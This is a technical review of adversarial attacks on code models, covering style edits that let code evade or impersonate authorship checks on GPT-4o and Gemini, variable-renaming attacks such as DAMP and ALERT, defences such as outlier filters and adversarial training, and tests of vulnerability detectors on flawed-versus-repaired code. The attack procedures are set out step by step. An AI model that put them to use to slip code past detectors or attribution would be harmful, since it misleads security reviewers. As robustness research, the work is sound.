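They then altered one program in each pair with the edits from Quiring and colleagues' attack. In the same-author pairs, the edits made one program look like someone else's work, which tests dodging. In the different-author pairs, they made one program imitate the author of the other, which tests impersonation. With a prompt that listed many features of coding style, GPT-4o's results were:

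| Programs | Same author recognised, out of 100 | Different authors recognised, out of 100 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94 | 76 | 85.0% |
| Altered | 56 | 75 | 65.5% |
| Altered, with a warning in the prompt | 59 | 81 | 70.0% |

The warning told GPT-4o that someone might have disguised the code and to look for remaining patterns. The warning raised its accuracy by 4.5 points, a small gain for a test with 200 pairs. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best accuracy under this attack was 60% without the warning and 59% with it.

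Dodging caused almost all of the damage. GPT-4o wrongly accepted 25 of the 100 impersonations, about as many as the 24 errors it made on ordinary pairs by different authors. With the simplest prompt, Gemini recognised 67 of the same-author pairs before the attack and 17 after it, but it correctly separated 96 of the different-author pairs both times. Impersonation may have failed partly because the models were verifying authorship. As with prose, verification requires a close match rather than the best score in a list of candidate authors.

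Choi and colleagues compare these results with the success rates of 77.3% and 81.3% against the older systems and conclude that language models appear more resilient. The comparison is unreliable, because the older systems chose among 204 authors and GPT-4o only answered yes or no. The 34.5% error rate that the paper treats as the attack's success rate also includes mistakes that GPT-4o would have made without the attack. On unaltered GitHub programs, GPT-4o named the right author out of 500 candidates 66% of the time by comparing them in small groups and advancing the winners. Choi and colleagues did not test this method under attack.

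### Are old attacks a fair test of new models?

The search chose the edits in this test for their effect on older classifiers, so the experiment measured whether they transfer to GPT-4o. A failed forgery may mean that GPT-4o is robust, or only that it relies on different clues. Quiring and colleagues deliberately left the layout unchanged, while two of the three prompts told the language models to consider indentation and comments. A real attacker could run a formatting tool and delete the comments first.

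*Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* tested models trained specifically for attribution, using 4,753 LeetCode solutions by 198 programmers. GPT-4o applied one edit at a time, following 28 different instructions, and the researchers used only the versions that had passed their checks. Some of the results were:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, no attack | Success rate of single edits |
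|---|---|---|---|
| PbNN | – | 32% | 42.2% |
| CodeBERT | 125 million | 60% | 17.8% |
| ContraBERT_C | 125 million | 66% | 15.7% |
| UniXcoder | 223 million | 68% | 25.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3 billion | 74% | 28.7% |
| Code Llama | 7 billion | 69% | 56.6% |

All the language models except Code Llama resisted the edits better than PbNN. The researchers could train only a small part of Code Llama, which may explain its weakness. The larger models relied on a few kinds of token, while the smaller ones used many. A model that uses many kinds still has useful clues after an edit that changes only loops or names.

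But no search combined these edits or chose them for their effect on a particular model. In the RoPGen experiments, the tree search evaded the recurrent network 45.2% of the time when it could make only one edit and 90.5% of the time when it could make five. Low success rates for single edits are therefore weak evidence of robustness against a determined attacker.

Results from the study's second attack, ALERT, support this doubt. ALERT, which the next section explains, renames variables using information from the victim's underlying pre-trained model. It succeeded 67% to 80% of the time against five of the language models, including CodeBERT and ContraBERT_C. GPT-4o's renaming edits succeeded only 18% to 25% of the time against the same five. Part of the difference may come from ALERT's more thorough search, but these models were clearly less robust than the single edits suggested.

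The researchers defend the weaker attack as more realistic because an outsider would not normally have access to a model's internals. But Quiring and colleagues' tree search doesn't need that access either. It could run directly against a fine-tuned model that reports its scores, choosing and combining several edits to suit that model. Against a service like GPT-4o that returns only yes or no, an attacker would need a hard-label search or a substitute model, and would have to pay for each query.

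## Renaming variables to mislead code models: DAMP and ALERT

A variable's name is an arbitrary label to a compiler, but programmers choose names that hint at what the variable is for, and models trained on their code learn to use these hints. An attacker can therefore change a model's prediction by renaming a variable, without changing the program's behaviour. Two such attacks are DAMP, which uses gradients to choose the new name, and ALERT, which needs only the model's output scores and searches for names that a programmer might plausibly have written.

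### How much a model depends on names

DAMP's main target was code2vec, the model that labelled the sorting function in the first section. Code2vec predicts a Java method's name from the method's body by splitting the body's syntax tree into paths and looking up a learned vector for each variable name.

Yefet and colleagues measured how much code2vec depends on variable names by replacing every variable with a marker for an unknown word. On methods the model had previously labelled correctly, its F1 score fell from 100 to 80. A version retrained without variable names scored 90. Names matter a good deal, but the model can often predict the right label from the rest of the code. The comparison slightly disadvantages the retrained model because the test includes only methods the original labelled correctly.

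### When a new name is safe

Renaming preserves behaviour only under certain conditions. Take this invented Java method, in which `size` is a field, a variable that belongs to the whole object:

```
int remaining(int used) {
    int left = size - used;
    return left;
}
```

An attacker can rename `left` to almost anything, as long as both occurrences change. If the attacker renames `used` to `size`, the method still compiles, but both occurrences of `size` in the subtraction now refer to the parameter, so the result is always 0. The attacker also can't safely rename the field inside this method alone, because the rest of the class still uses the old name, or rename the method, because other code calls it by that name.

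A safe attack therefore renames only local variables and parameters, changes every occurrence, and uses a legal name that doesn't clash with any other. DAMP checks for clashes with other variables. ALERT uses only names that don't appear in the original code and skips variables that share a name with a field. These rules make renaming easier to get right than most of the style edits in the previous section.

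### DAMP: a gradient over all possible names

DAMP, short for Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs, requires white-box access. Like HotFlip, it uses one-hot vectors, but the vector v for a variable has one entry for every name in the model's vocabulary instead of every letter of the alphabet. For a targeted attack, DAMP takes one step that lowers the loss J for the wanted label y_bad:

v′ = v − η · ∇ᵥ J(θ, c, y_bad)

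Here c is the program, θ the model's weights, which stay fixed, and η the size of the step. The result v′ is no longer a one-hot vector, so DAMP picks the name with the largest entry. With three names, invented gradients and η = 0.5, the step looks like this:

| Name | Entry before | Gradient | Entry after |
|---|---|---|---|
| `array` | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| `list` | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| `ttypes` | 0 | −6 | 3 |

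DAMP would choose `ttypes`, rename every occurrence of `array`, and test the new program, since the gradient gives only an estimate of the rename's effect. If the model still doesn't predict the label the attacker wants, DAMP computes a new gradient and repeats the step. Against code2vec, it follows the two best names at each of two steps, so it tests about six names for one variable. An untargeted attack instead moves in the direction that raises the loss for the correct label.

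The same technique works for dead-code insertion, which adds code that has no effect on the result. DAMP declares an unused variable at the end of the method, gives it a random name, and then searches for a better one. On the sorting function, the two kinds of edit produced these labels:

| Edit | Predicted name | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | `sort` | 98.54% |
| Rename `array` to `ttypes` | `contains` | 99.97% |
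| Rename `array` to `mstyleids` | `get` | 99.99% |
| Rename `array` to `possiblematches` | `indexOf` | 86.99% |
| Add the unused variable `upperhexdigits` | `escape` | 100% |

Most of the adversarial names that DAMP found didn't work on other programs, but a few inserted lines fooled the model on several. Adding `int introsorter = 0;` made code2vec predict the name `sort`, with 100% probability, for both a method that reverses an array and a method that searches. Introsort is a sorting algorithm, so the model had probably learned to associate such names with sorting.

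A programmer or an automated tool can easily delete an unused variable before the model sees the code. Some dead code is harder to spot, and no procedure can detect all of it.

### Results by model and language

Yefet and colleagues also attacked two graph neural networks, GGNN and GNN-FiLM, on C# code. These models fill a gap in a program by choosing among two to five variables of the right type. DAMP renamed a variable that was neither the correct answer nor the attacker's target. In one example, renaming `destination` to `scsqbhj` in one method made GGNN choose `SourceType` instead of `DestinationType` in another method. The completed program would compile but contain a bug.

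All the test programs were ones that the model had handled correctly. The success rates were:

| Model | Edit | Any wrong answer, DAMP | Any wrong answer, random names | Chosen wrong answer, DAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec (Java) | Rename a variable | 94.0% | 65.9% | 17.2% to 89.6% |
| code2vec (Java) | Add an unused variable | 78.2% | 45.1% | 1.7% to 77.4% |
| GGNN (C#) | Rename a variable | 42.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% |
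| GNN-FiLM (C#) | Rename a variable | 16.5% | 4.4% | 12.4% |

The paper's headline figure of 89% for targeted attacks is for `mergeFrom`, the best result among ten target labels. The average over the ten is about 39%. Untargeted attacks succeeded 94% of the time, but random names fooled code2vec on about two-thirds of the methods in the same number of trials, so much of the weakness could be found without a gradient.

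A simple baseline chooses the variable name whose occurrences in the training data are most concentrated in methods with the target label. It beat DAMP's gradient-based renaming on four of the ten labels, including `run`, where it succeeded 59.1% of the time compared with DAMP's 48.5%. Using the target label itself as the variable name worked far less often.

The table doesn't show that C# models are more robust than Java models. The two graph networks were tested on a different task with very few possible answers, while code2vec predicted one of about 200,000 method names. The graph networks also process names character by character, and DAMP took up to ten steps when attacking GNN-FiLM.

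### ALERT: names that fit the code

A name such as `scsqbhj` would stand out in a code review. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) makes naturalness its central requirement, meaning that edited code should look like code a person would write. The paper cites a study of the Eclipse and Mozilla projects in which reviewers rejected 21.7% of patches for bad names or broken coding conventions. Naturalness matters to an attacker only if a person will review the code.

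ALERT was designed to improve on MHM (2020), which also works without gradients. MHM picks a variable, draws random replacements from a large fixed list, and uses the model's scores to decide whether to accept one. Like LBA, it relies on Metropolis–Hastings sampling. In a C function that checks whether a buffer is empty, MHM renamed `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, while ALERT fooled the same model by renaming it to `queue`.

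ALERT gets its candidates from a pre-trained code model, usually the public model from which the victim was built:

1. It splits the variable's name into fragments, as the model does. For example, `index2dict` becomes `index`, `2` and `dict`.
2. The pre-trained model predicts likely replacements for each fragment from the surrounding code.
3. ALERT combines these fragments into new names, compares their vectors with those of the original name, and keeps the 30 most similar out of 60. It repeats this for every place where the variable occurs and pools the results.
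4. It removes duplicates, reserved words and illegal names.

ALERT then decides which variable to replace first. It hides each occurrence of a variable's name in turn and measures how far the victim model's score for the correct label drops. The variable's importance is the sum of these drops. Suppose the score is 0.80 and `buffer` occurs twice. If hiding the first occurrence lowers the score to 0.70 and hiding the second lowers it to 0.65, the importance of `buffer` is 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25. A variable that occurs four times, with a drop of 0.08 each time, has an importance of 0.32, so ALERT replaces it before `buffer`.

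A greedy search goes through this list in order, tries every candidate for each variable, and keeps the one that lowers the score most. If it reaches the end without changing the label, a genetic algorithm starts from versions of the program that each contain one of the greedy search's replacements.

### ALERT against MHM

Yang and colleagues attacked two pre-trained models, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, after training them on three tasks. The models had to predict whether a C function contains a vulnerability, whether two Java methods do the same thing (clone detection), and which of 70 people wrote a Python file. The success rates were:

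| Victim and task | Accuracy, no attack | MHM with ALERT's names | ALERT, greedy search only | ALERT, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, vulnerabilities | 63.8% | 35.7% | 49.4% | 53.6% |
| CodeBERT, clones | 97.0% | 20.1% | 23.2% | 27.8% |
| CodeBERT, authors | 90.4% | 19.3% | 30.3% | 35.8% |
| GraphCodeBERT, vulnerabilities | 63.7% | 55.2% | 72.0% | 77.0% |
| GraphCodeBERT, clones | 97.4% | 3.4% | 6.8% | 8.0% |
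| GraphCodeBERT, authors | 89.5% | 32.1% | 46.8% | 61.5% |

Yang and colleagues made MHM choose from ALERT's candidates instead of its own list, so the comparison is between search methods. ALERT's search was better in all six cases and used about half as many queries. The table doesn't show whether ALERT fools models more often than the original MHM does.

The highest rates are for vulnerability prediction, where both models were right only about 64% of the time before the attack. Because the task has only two possible answers, many of their correct predictions may have been made with low confidence, so a small change could reverse them. The authorship results come from only 132 test files.

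In the human study, four people with at least four years of programming experience each reviewed 100 short C functions. For each function, they saw unlabeled versions by ALERT, by MHM, and by MHM using ALERT's candidate names. They rated the statement "The new variable name looks natural and preserves the original meaning" from 1 to 5. ALERT averaged 3.95. MHM averaged 1.86 in the results section, though the paper's introduction gives 2.18. MHM with ALERT's candidates scored only slightly lower than ALERT, so the improvement came from the source of the names, not the search.

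Four raters is a small sample, and the statement they rated combines two judgments. A name can look natural and still mislead. For example, `queue` is an ordinary name, but it suggests a particular kind of data structure that `buffer` does not.

### More successful attacks, less natural code

A year later, Du, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, compared five attacks and let MHM use its own names. They attacked CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART on clone detection, vulnerability detection and code summarisation, in which a model describes a function in words. An attack on a summary succeeded only if the new summary scored zero for overlap with the reference text. The averages over all nine combinations were:

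| Attack | How it edits the code | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | Random names | 57.8% | 1,614 |
| WIR-Random | Random names, most important variables first | 38.8% | 213 |
| ACCENT | Names with similar vectors | 36.4% | 160 |
| ALERT | Names predicted from context | 20.3% | 1,946 |
| StyleTransfer | Changed loops, added log statements and similar edits | 12.1% | 446 |

Du and colleagues then measured naturalness by the share of names changed, the share of all tokens changed, the number of characters changed, and how similar CodeBERT's vectors for the code were before and after the attack. MHM and WIR-Random did worst. ALERT did best on average on every measure except the share of tokens changed, where ACCENT did best. So attacks that succeeded more often tended to produce less natural code. One explanation they offer is that random names make a program unlike the training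 data, and a model is more likely to fail on such programs.

No people rated the code in this study, and the similarity measure favours ALERT because ALERT itself selects names using vectors from a pre-trained model. The trade-off between attack success and natural names is also weak. ACCENT succeeded considerably more often than ALERT with about a twelfth of the queries, and its names were still more natural than random ones.

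The study also partly replicates the ALERT experiments. On the same clone-detection data, with the original paper's settings, ALERT fooled CodeBERT 14.5% of the time, about half the rate Yang and colleagues reported. Du and colleagues don't explain the difference. For vulnerability detection, they used a different dataset, on which CodeBERT was 98.7% accurate before the attack and ALERT succeeded only 4.2% of the time. But on authorship attribution, ALERT did better in the LeetCode tests described in the previous section than in Yang and colleagues' own tests.

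Du and colleagues also varied which names MHM could change, with a limit of three per program. For clone detection, names in `for` statements were the most effective, with a success rate of 26.1%, compared with 11.3% for names in `return` statements. For vulnerability detection, names in `if` statements were the most effective, at 21.1%. For code summaries, changing the method's name and parameters succeeded 88.8% of the time. That last figure overstates the threat, because a method's name often summarises what the method does, so removing it takes away much of the evidence, and changing it in one place would break any code that calls the method.

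They used these findings to build BeamAttack, which starts with the most promising kinds of statement and keeps several partly edited programs as candidates. Like ALERT, it uses context to choose replacement names. Against CodeBERT, it raised the success rate on clone detection from 14.5% to 22.4%, but on vulnerability detection the rate rose only from 4.2% to 5.0%.

### Better sources of names: RNNS and CODA

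A pre-trained model tends to generate similar names, which limits what ALERT can find. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, instead collected real variable names from public code and represented each one as a vector. Their attack, RNNS, uses the results of earlier trials to predict where in the vector space a better name might lie.

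Suppose the best name so far has the vector E(current), and the best name before it had E(previous). The difference between them is a direction in which the victim's score has been falling. RNNS averages this direction with earlier ones, giving more weight to recent steps, and adds the average to E(current):

seed = E(current) + averaged direction

It tests the 60 real names closest to this point. Each must also have a cosine similarity of more than 0.85 to the original name and differ from it in length by fewer than four characters.

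Finding the 60 names takes no queries, but testing them does, which may be why the savings were uneven. RNNS had a higher success rate than MHM and ALERT on all 18 victim models, but used the fewest queries on only eight. Zhang and colleagues judged the size of the edits by how many variables changed and how much the length of the names changed, neither of which shows whether a programmer would find a name natural.

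CODA takes its ideas from programs that the model puts in a different class. Tian, Chen and Jin (2023), in *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*, describe the attack in these steps:

1. It finds the label to which the model gives the second-highest score, since this is probably the easiest wrong answer to reach.
2. It selects training programs that the model correctly gives that label, preferring those that differ little from the program under attack.
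3. It changes the structure of the attacked program to resemble theirs, for example by turning `for` loops into `while` loops or `i++` into `i = i + 1`.
4. It renames variables to names that occur in those programs, and favours names close in meaning to the originals.

In the CODA paper's example, CodeBERT correctly labels a program `sort` with 96.52% probability. CODA uses a palindrome checker as a reference, changing the sorting program's loops to `while` loops and renaming `a` to `t` and `n` to `len`. The program still sorts, but CodeBERT now labels it `palindrome` with 90.88% probability. ALERT failed on this program, even though CODA's successful version uses only ordinary names.

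CODA resembles the impersonation attack in *RoPGen*, which copies habits from another programmer's files. Across 15 victim models, CODA exposed 72.5% more errors than ALERT on average and took 197 hours in total, compared with 375 for ALERT. However, it needs programs from the victim's training data. Developers testing a model have these, but an outside attacker may have to find a substitute.

### Filtering out suspicious names

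Yefet and colleagues tested a filter that detects out-of-place variable names. For each variable in a method, it measures the distance between the variable's vector and the average vector of all the other names and constants. If the most distant variable is more than 2.7 away, the filter hides its name from the model. Lowering this threshold stops more attacks but also hides more names that no attacker changed.

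The table compares the filter with other defences for code2vec. The success rates are for DAMP's renaming attack:

| Defence | F1, no attack | Any wrong label | The label `run` |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 94.0% | 48.5% |
| Outlier filter | 97.9 | 25.7% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial training | 95.0 | 31.2% | 5.5% |
| One final round of training on adversarial examples | 85.1 | 86.4% | 31.1% |
| Vocabulary limited to 100,000 names | 99.0 | 97.4% | 67.5% |
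| Retraining without variable names | 90.4 | 0% | 0% |

Removing variable names protects completely against renaming but lowers F1 by almost ten points. The filter lowers F1 by about two points and requires no retraining. Adversarial training lowers it by five points and makes training about three times slower, because each program contributes both its ordinary loss and the loss for a renamed version. Limiting the vocabulary to ignore rare names did not help.

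The filter's protection varied with the target label. When the attacker wanted the label `load`, the filter reduced the success rate only from 44.4% to 39.7%, while adversarial training reduced it to 11.7%. Yefet and colleagues also assumed that the attacker doesn't know about the filter. An informed attacker could avoid names beyond its threshold, and attacks such as ALERT already look for names close to the original. The filter's results are therefore best read as measuring protection against standard DAMP.

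### Training against sequences of edits

An attacker can combine renaming with other edits. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, defined an attacker who applies a sequence q of k edits to a program x. They trained models to minimise the loss under the worst such sequence:

min over w of E[ max over q of L(w, q(x), y) ]

Here w is the model's weights, y is the correct label, and L is the loss. *FreeLB* uses an objective of the same form, but its inner search changes word vectors instead of programs.

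Searching all sequences of edits during training would take too long. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore prepared edited programs in advance and left a gap wherever an edit needs a name or a piece of text. One edit, for example, adds `if (false) { int ___ = 0; }`. A gradient search like DAMP's filled the gaps with the most damaging tokens every one or two passes through the training data. They trained only against single edits, chosen from eight types, and then tested the models against sequences of five.

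The task was again to predict a method's name. One model was an LSTM that reads the program as a series of tokens, and the other was code2seq, a successor to code2vec that reads paths through the syntax tree. Their F1 scores on one set of Java programs were:

| Model and training | No attack | One edit | Five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, ordinary | 32.3 | 17.2 | 9.8 |
| LSTM, adversarial | 37.8 | 32.8 | 29.7 |
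| code2seq, ordinary | 39.2 | 19.6 | 12.1 |
| code2seq, adversarial | 40.6 | 27.5 | 22.0 |

Training against one edit clearly helped against five edits, especially for the LSTM. On Python programs from the same collection, this training raised the LSTM's score under a single edit by 16.0 points but code2seq's by only 2.8. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suspect that code2seq remains vulnerable because one edit can alter many of its input paths.

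Unlike the defences for code2vec, this training did not lower the scores on unaltered Java programs, and the LSTM's score rose by more than five points. The LSTM improved just as much when random tokens filled the gaps, so this gain probably came from training on more varied programs. Choosing the most damaging tokens did help under attack, raising the score for five edits from 25.1 to 29.7.

The five-edit scores overstate the models' robustness, because the attack tried only 10 of the 32,768 possible sequences of edit types for each program. When it tried 50, the adversarially trained LSTM's score fell from 29.7 to 27.4.

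Renaming a local variable was one of the weaker edits in these tests. On another set of Java programs, it lowered the ordinary LSTM's F1 by 2.2 points, while wrapping the method in an error handler with a well-chosen name lowered it by 9.4. Against code2vec, however, renaming did more damage than inserting dead code. The models process names differently, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues picked the variable at random.

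Strictly speaking, some of their edits also change the program's behaviour. An added print statement prints an extra line, and renaming a field in only one method can break the rest of the class. These edits are still useful for training, since the method's correct name stays the same.

Yang and colleagues also retrained their models on ALERT's adversarial examples. CodeBERT then correctly classified 87.6% of the examples that had fooled it, and GraphCodeBERT 92.3%. These examples were built against the models before retraining, so the percentages don't measure how often a new search would succeed against the retrained models. The *RoPGen* results suggest that such training may not protect against a different kind of search.

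## Vulnerability detectors tested on equivalent code

A vulnerability detector predicts whether source code contains a security flaw. Most published detectors examine one function at a time. ALERT misled such detectors by renaming variables. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, used a wider range of edits to test whether detectors with high benchmark scores recognise flaws at all.

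### When the label should stay and when it should change

Take this invented C function, which returns item number `i` from a list of `count` items:

```
int get(int *items, int count, int i) {
    return items[i];
}
```

If `i` is larger than the list, the program reads memory that doesn't belong to the list, which is a common kind of security flaw. A programmer can repair the function by adding a check before the `return` line:

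```
    if (i < 0 || i >= count) return -1;
```

Let g(c) be the correct label for the code c, and let t be an edit. If t renames `items` to `list`, the flaw remains and g(t(c)) = g(c). If t adds the check, the flaw disappears and g(t(c)) ≠ g(c). A good detector gives the same label after the renaming and a different one after the repair. Both tests are necessary because a detector that labels every function vulnerable would pass the renaming test.

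Risse and Böhme call an edit semantics-preserving if it leaves the correct label unchanged, even if it changes the program's behaviour. For example, reordering a function's parameters breaks the program unless every call to the function is updated to match, but it doesn't remove any flaw inside the function.

### Eleven edits and six detectors

They wrote 11 edits:

| Kind | Edits |
|---|---|
| Renaming | Give the parameters random names; rename the function |
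| Reordering | Change the order of the parameters; move the function's code into a separate function |
| Insertion | Add code that never runs; add a comment; add white space; add and call an extra function; add code from the training set as a comment |
| Removal | Delete all comments |
| Random choice | Apply one of the other ten, picked at random for each function |

The six detectors were pre-trained code models, including CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder. Five came from the public leaderboard of CodeXGLUE, a set of benchmarks for code models. Risse and Böhme trained the detectors on two datasets. The CodeXGLUE data, also known as Devign, contains 26,400 C functions from the open-source projects FFmpeg and QEMU, 45.6% labelled vulnerable. The VulDeePecker data contains 61,600 samples of C and C++ code, about 29% labelled vulnerable.

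The first algorithm in the paper measures how each edit affects a detector under three conditions. It edits only the test functions, then edits the training and test functions in the same way, and finally edits them in different ways. On unedited functions, the detectors averaged 65.7% accuracy on CodeXGLUE and an F1 score of about 87 on VulDeePecker. The average changes from those scores, in points, were:

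| Training functions | Test functions | CodeXGLUE, accuracy | VulDeePecker, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Edited | −2.5 | −4.3 |
| Edited | Edited in the same way | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Edited | Edited in a different way | −3.2 | −5.9 |

Training on an edit recovered about two-thirds of the performance lost to that edit, but did not protect against other edits. Earlier studies had reported that such training carries over to new attacks, but Risse and Böhme point out that these studies trained and tested on similar edits, such as two ways of renaming variables. The *RoPGen* results on authorship had a similar limit.

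The paper concludes that the detectors "severely overfit" to the edits in their training data. It reports that training on a different edit from the one tested made the losses 30.2% larger on CodeXGLUE and 77.5% larger on VulDeePecker. These percentages are large because the original losses were small. The extra loss was 0.7 points on CodeXGLUE and 1.6 on VulDeePecker, where two of the six detectors did slightly better. The evidence that training on one edit fails to help with another is stronger than the evidence that it does harm.

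The detectors recovered part of the lost accuracy when they were trained on functions with a random mix of edits that excluded the test edit. However, several of the 11 edits are alike, so the mix often included one similar to the test edit.

The averages also hide large differences between edits. Adding white space lowered accuracy by less than one point on average, and renaming lowered it by about one point or less. Reordering the parameters lowered it by 2.3 to 10.6 points, and adding a function by 1.8 to 18.1, depending on the detector. These figures can understate how many answers changed, because wrong answers that become right offset right answers that become wrong.

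UniXcoder was the most accurate detector on unedited CodeXGLUE functions, at 69.3%, but its accuracy fell the most on edited ones, by 4.3 points on average. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports an average drop of only 0.1% for UniXcoder with another set of edits. A model's robustness score therefore depends heavily on which edits the test uses. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of language models and smaller specialised detectors, found little correlation between robustness and accuracy on ordinary code.

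### Telling a flawed function from its repaired version

For the second algorithm, Risse and Böhme built a dataset called VulnPatchPairs. They took the vulnerable functions in the CodeXGLUE data and retrieved the repaired version of each from the project's history. The result is 26,200 functions, half flawed and half repaired. They then trained each detector once on the standard data and once on the pairs, and tested it on both:

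| Detector | Trained on standard data, tested on standard data | Trained on standard data, tested on pairs | Trained on pairs, tested on pairs | Trained on pairs, tested on standard data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 69.3% | 41.4% | 61.6% | 54.6% |
| CoTexT | 67.3% | 50.3% | 60.7% | 57.5% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 65.5% | 34.2% | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| CodeBERT | 65.1% | 29.4% | 57.1% | 54.8% |
| VulBERTa | 63.9% | 52.7% | 60.2% | 56.4% |
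| PLBART | 63.3% | 52.4% | 59.8% | 57.2% |
| Average | 65.7% | 43.4% | 59.8% | 55.9% |

None of the detectors trained on standard data scored more than 2.7 points above guessing on the pairs. Risse and Böhme conclude that the detectors cannot distinguish flawed functions from repaired ones. That conclusion fits CoTexT, VulBERTa and PLBART well, but it fits CodeBERT less well, because CodeBERT scored only 29.4%. A detector that always gave both versions the same answer would score exactly 50%, so CodeBERT flagged far more repaired functions than flawed ones. It did respond to some difference between them, but in the wrong direction.

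Function length may be part of the explanation. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, found that the repaired function was longer in 87.5% of their pairs, since repairs usually add code. A detector that had learned to associate long functions with flaws would tend to flag the repaired version instead of the vulnerable one.

Training on pairs raised the average accuracy on pairs to 59.8%, but these detectors averaged only 55.9% on the standard data. That is better than a coin flip, as the paper notes, but a detector that never flagged anything would score about 54%, the share of functions in that dataset labelled not vulnerable.

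Wrong labels explain some of the errors. Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable. They found a flaw in 68, found none in 23 and could not decide about nine. If a function never had a flaw, a perfect detector would mark both versions as safe and lose one of the two points for that pair. At these rates, it would still score between 84% and 88.5% on the pairs, far above any of the results.

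### What the benchmark scores measure

A detector can score well without recognising flaws if other features of the code correlate with the label. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) found artefacts in the VulDeePecker data that occur in only one class. It concludes that the original VulDeePecker detector relied on combinations of them. Before training, Risse and Böhme replaced more obvious clues they had found in the same data, such as the word "bad" in a comment above a flawed function. The detectors' high scores on this dataset are therefore weak evidence that they recognise flaws.

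Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, tested this explanation more directly. They trained a simple classifier only on the number of times each word occurs in a function. These counts don't show whether a check comes before or after the line it should protect, but the classifier's results on three popular datasets were comparable to those of the best published detectors.

The same study gives reason to doubt that a function's code alone determines whether it is vulnerable. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours reviewing 300 functions labelled vulnerable, 100 from each dataset, and confirmed a flaw in 151. In all 151 cases, they needed information from outside the function. Similarly, the missing check in the invented function `get` does no harm if all the code that calls `get` checks `i` first, but a detector given only `get` can't determine whether that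 happens.

Some of the detectors' failures on the paired test may therefore occur because even an expert couldn't tell from the function alone whether it is vulnerable. This doesn't make the high scores on standard data more credible, because the functions there lack the same context. Together, the word-count and paired tests give good reason to think that those scores largely reflect features unrelated to the flaw, though they don't prove that a detector never recognises a flaw.

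The results on the edited functions are weaker evidence for this diagnosis. The average loss of 2.5 points shows that irrelevant features affect some answers, but the detectors kept most of their accuracy. That doesn't show that they recognise flaws, because even a classifier based on word counts would be unaffected by added white space.

### An audit of published edits

All these tests rely on edits that are supposed to leave the code's behavior unchanged. The audit by Hort and colleagues found that 23 of 39 published edits changed it. The 39 came from four projects, including *RoPGen* and those of Quiring and colleagues and of Risse and Böhme.

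One faulty edit moved the declaration of a loop counter inside the loop. A later loop in the same function used the same counter, which no longer existed there, so the code would not compile. Other faults appeared because the researchers applied the edits to new material. For instance, *RoPGen*'s renaming edit did not handle the assembly code (low-level instructions) that some C functions contain. An edit that works on short contest programs can fail on code from a large project, so the 23 edits the audit faulted were not necessarily wrong in the original experiments. Shared code for such edits therefore needs checking again on each new dataset.

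Hort and colleagues then tried to use the 16 remaining edits to reduce detectors' errors. If a detector's label depends on irrelevant details, a vote over several equivalent versions of a function might cancel out the errors. They used the edits to produce about six versions of each Devign test function and ran VulBERTa and PLBART on all of them. The edits changed the detectors' labels in 49% of cases, about equally often in each direction.

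The vote made the detectors less accurate. VulBERTa was 64.7% accurate on the original functions but 52.5% accurate when the researchers averaged its scores over the original and edited versions. Averaging the two detectors' scores on the original functions alone gave 62.5%. None of the combinations was more accurate than VulBERTa by itself.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Risse and Böhme, whose version of VulBERTa lost only 1.7 points on average when they edited the test functions. Here, the edits changed 49% of answers, roughly what one would expect if the answers before and after the edit were unrelated. The edits mostly touched white space, comments and unused code, so such a large effect could come from a difference in how the two teams prepared the code. The failed vote is therefore only weak evidence against combining answers.

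### Detectors built on large language models

In September 2026, Cichoń and Dmitruk published flawed-versus-repaired tests of 68 models, including large commercial ones. They asked each model for a verdict on each function separately, three times, and used the majority answer. Each pair then has one of four outcomes: both answers right, both functions flagged, both cleared, or the two answers reversed. The net score is the share of pairs with both answers right minus the share reversed. Some results on 1,000 pairs were:

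| Model | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 | 66.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 6.8 | 52.4 |

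GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 in the table but got only about one pair in nine right. F1 tends to be higher for models that flag many functions. On a balanced set, a model that flags every function finds all the flaws and is right half the time, so its F1 is 67 even though it gets no pairs right. Across 42 model-dataset combinations, F1 correlated at 0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both functions, but at only 0.16 with the share of pairs it got right.

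The net score corrects for this. Suppose a model flags every function with probability p, regardless of its code. It gets both functions in a pair right with probability p(1 − p) and both wrong with the same probability, so its net score is zero for any p. For 37 of the 68 models, the net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Nearly all the models also gave both functions in a pair the same answer more often than independent guesses would, which suggests that their answers depend largely on the code the two functions share.

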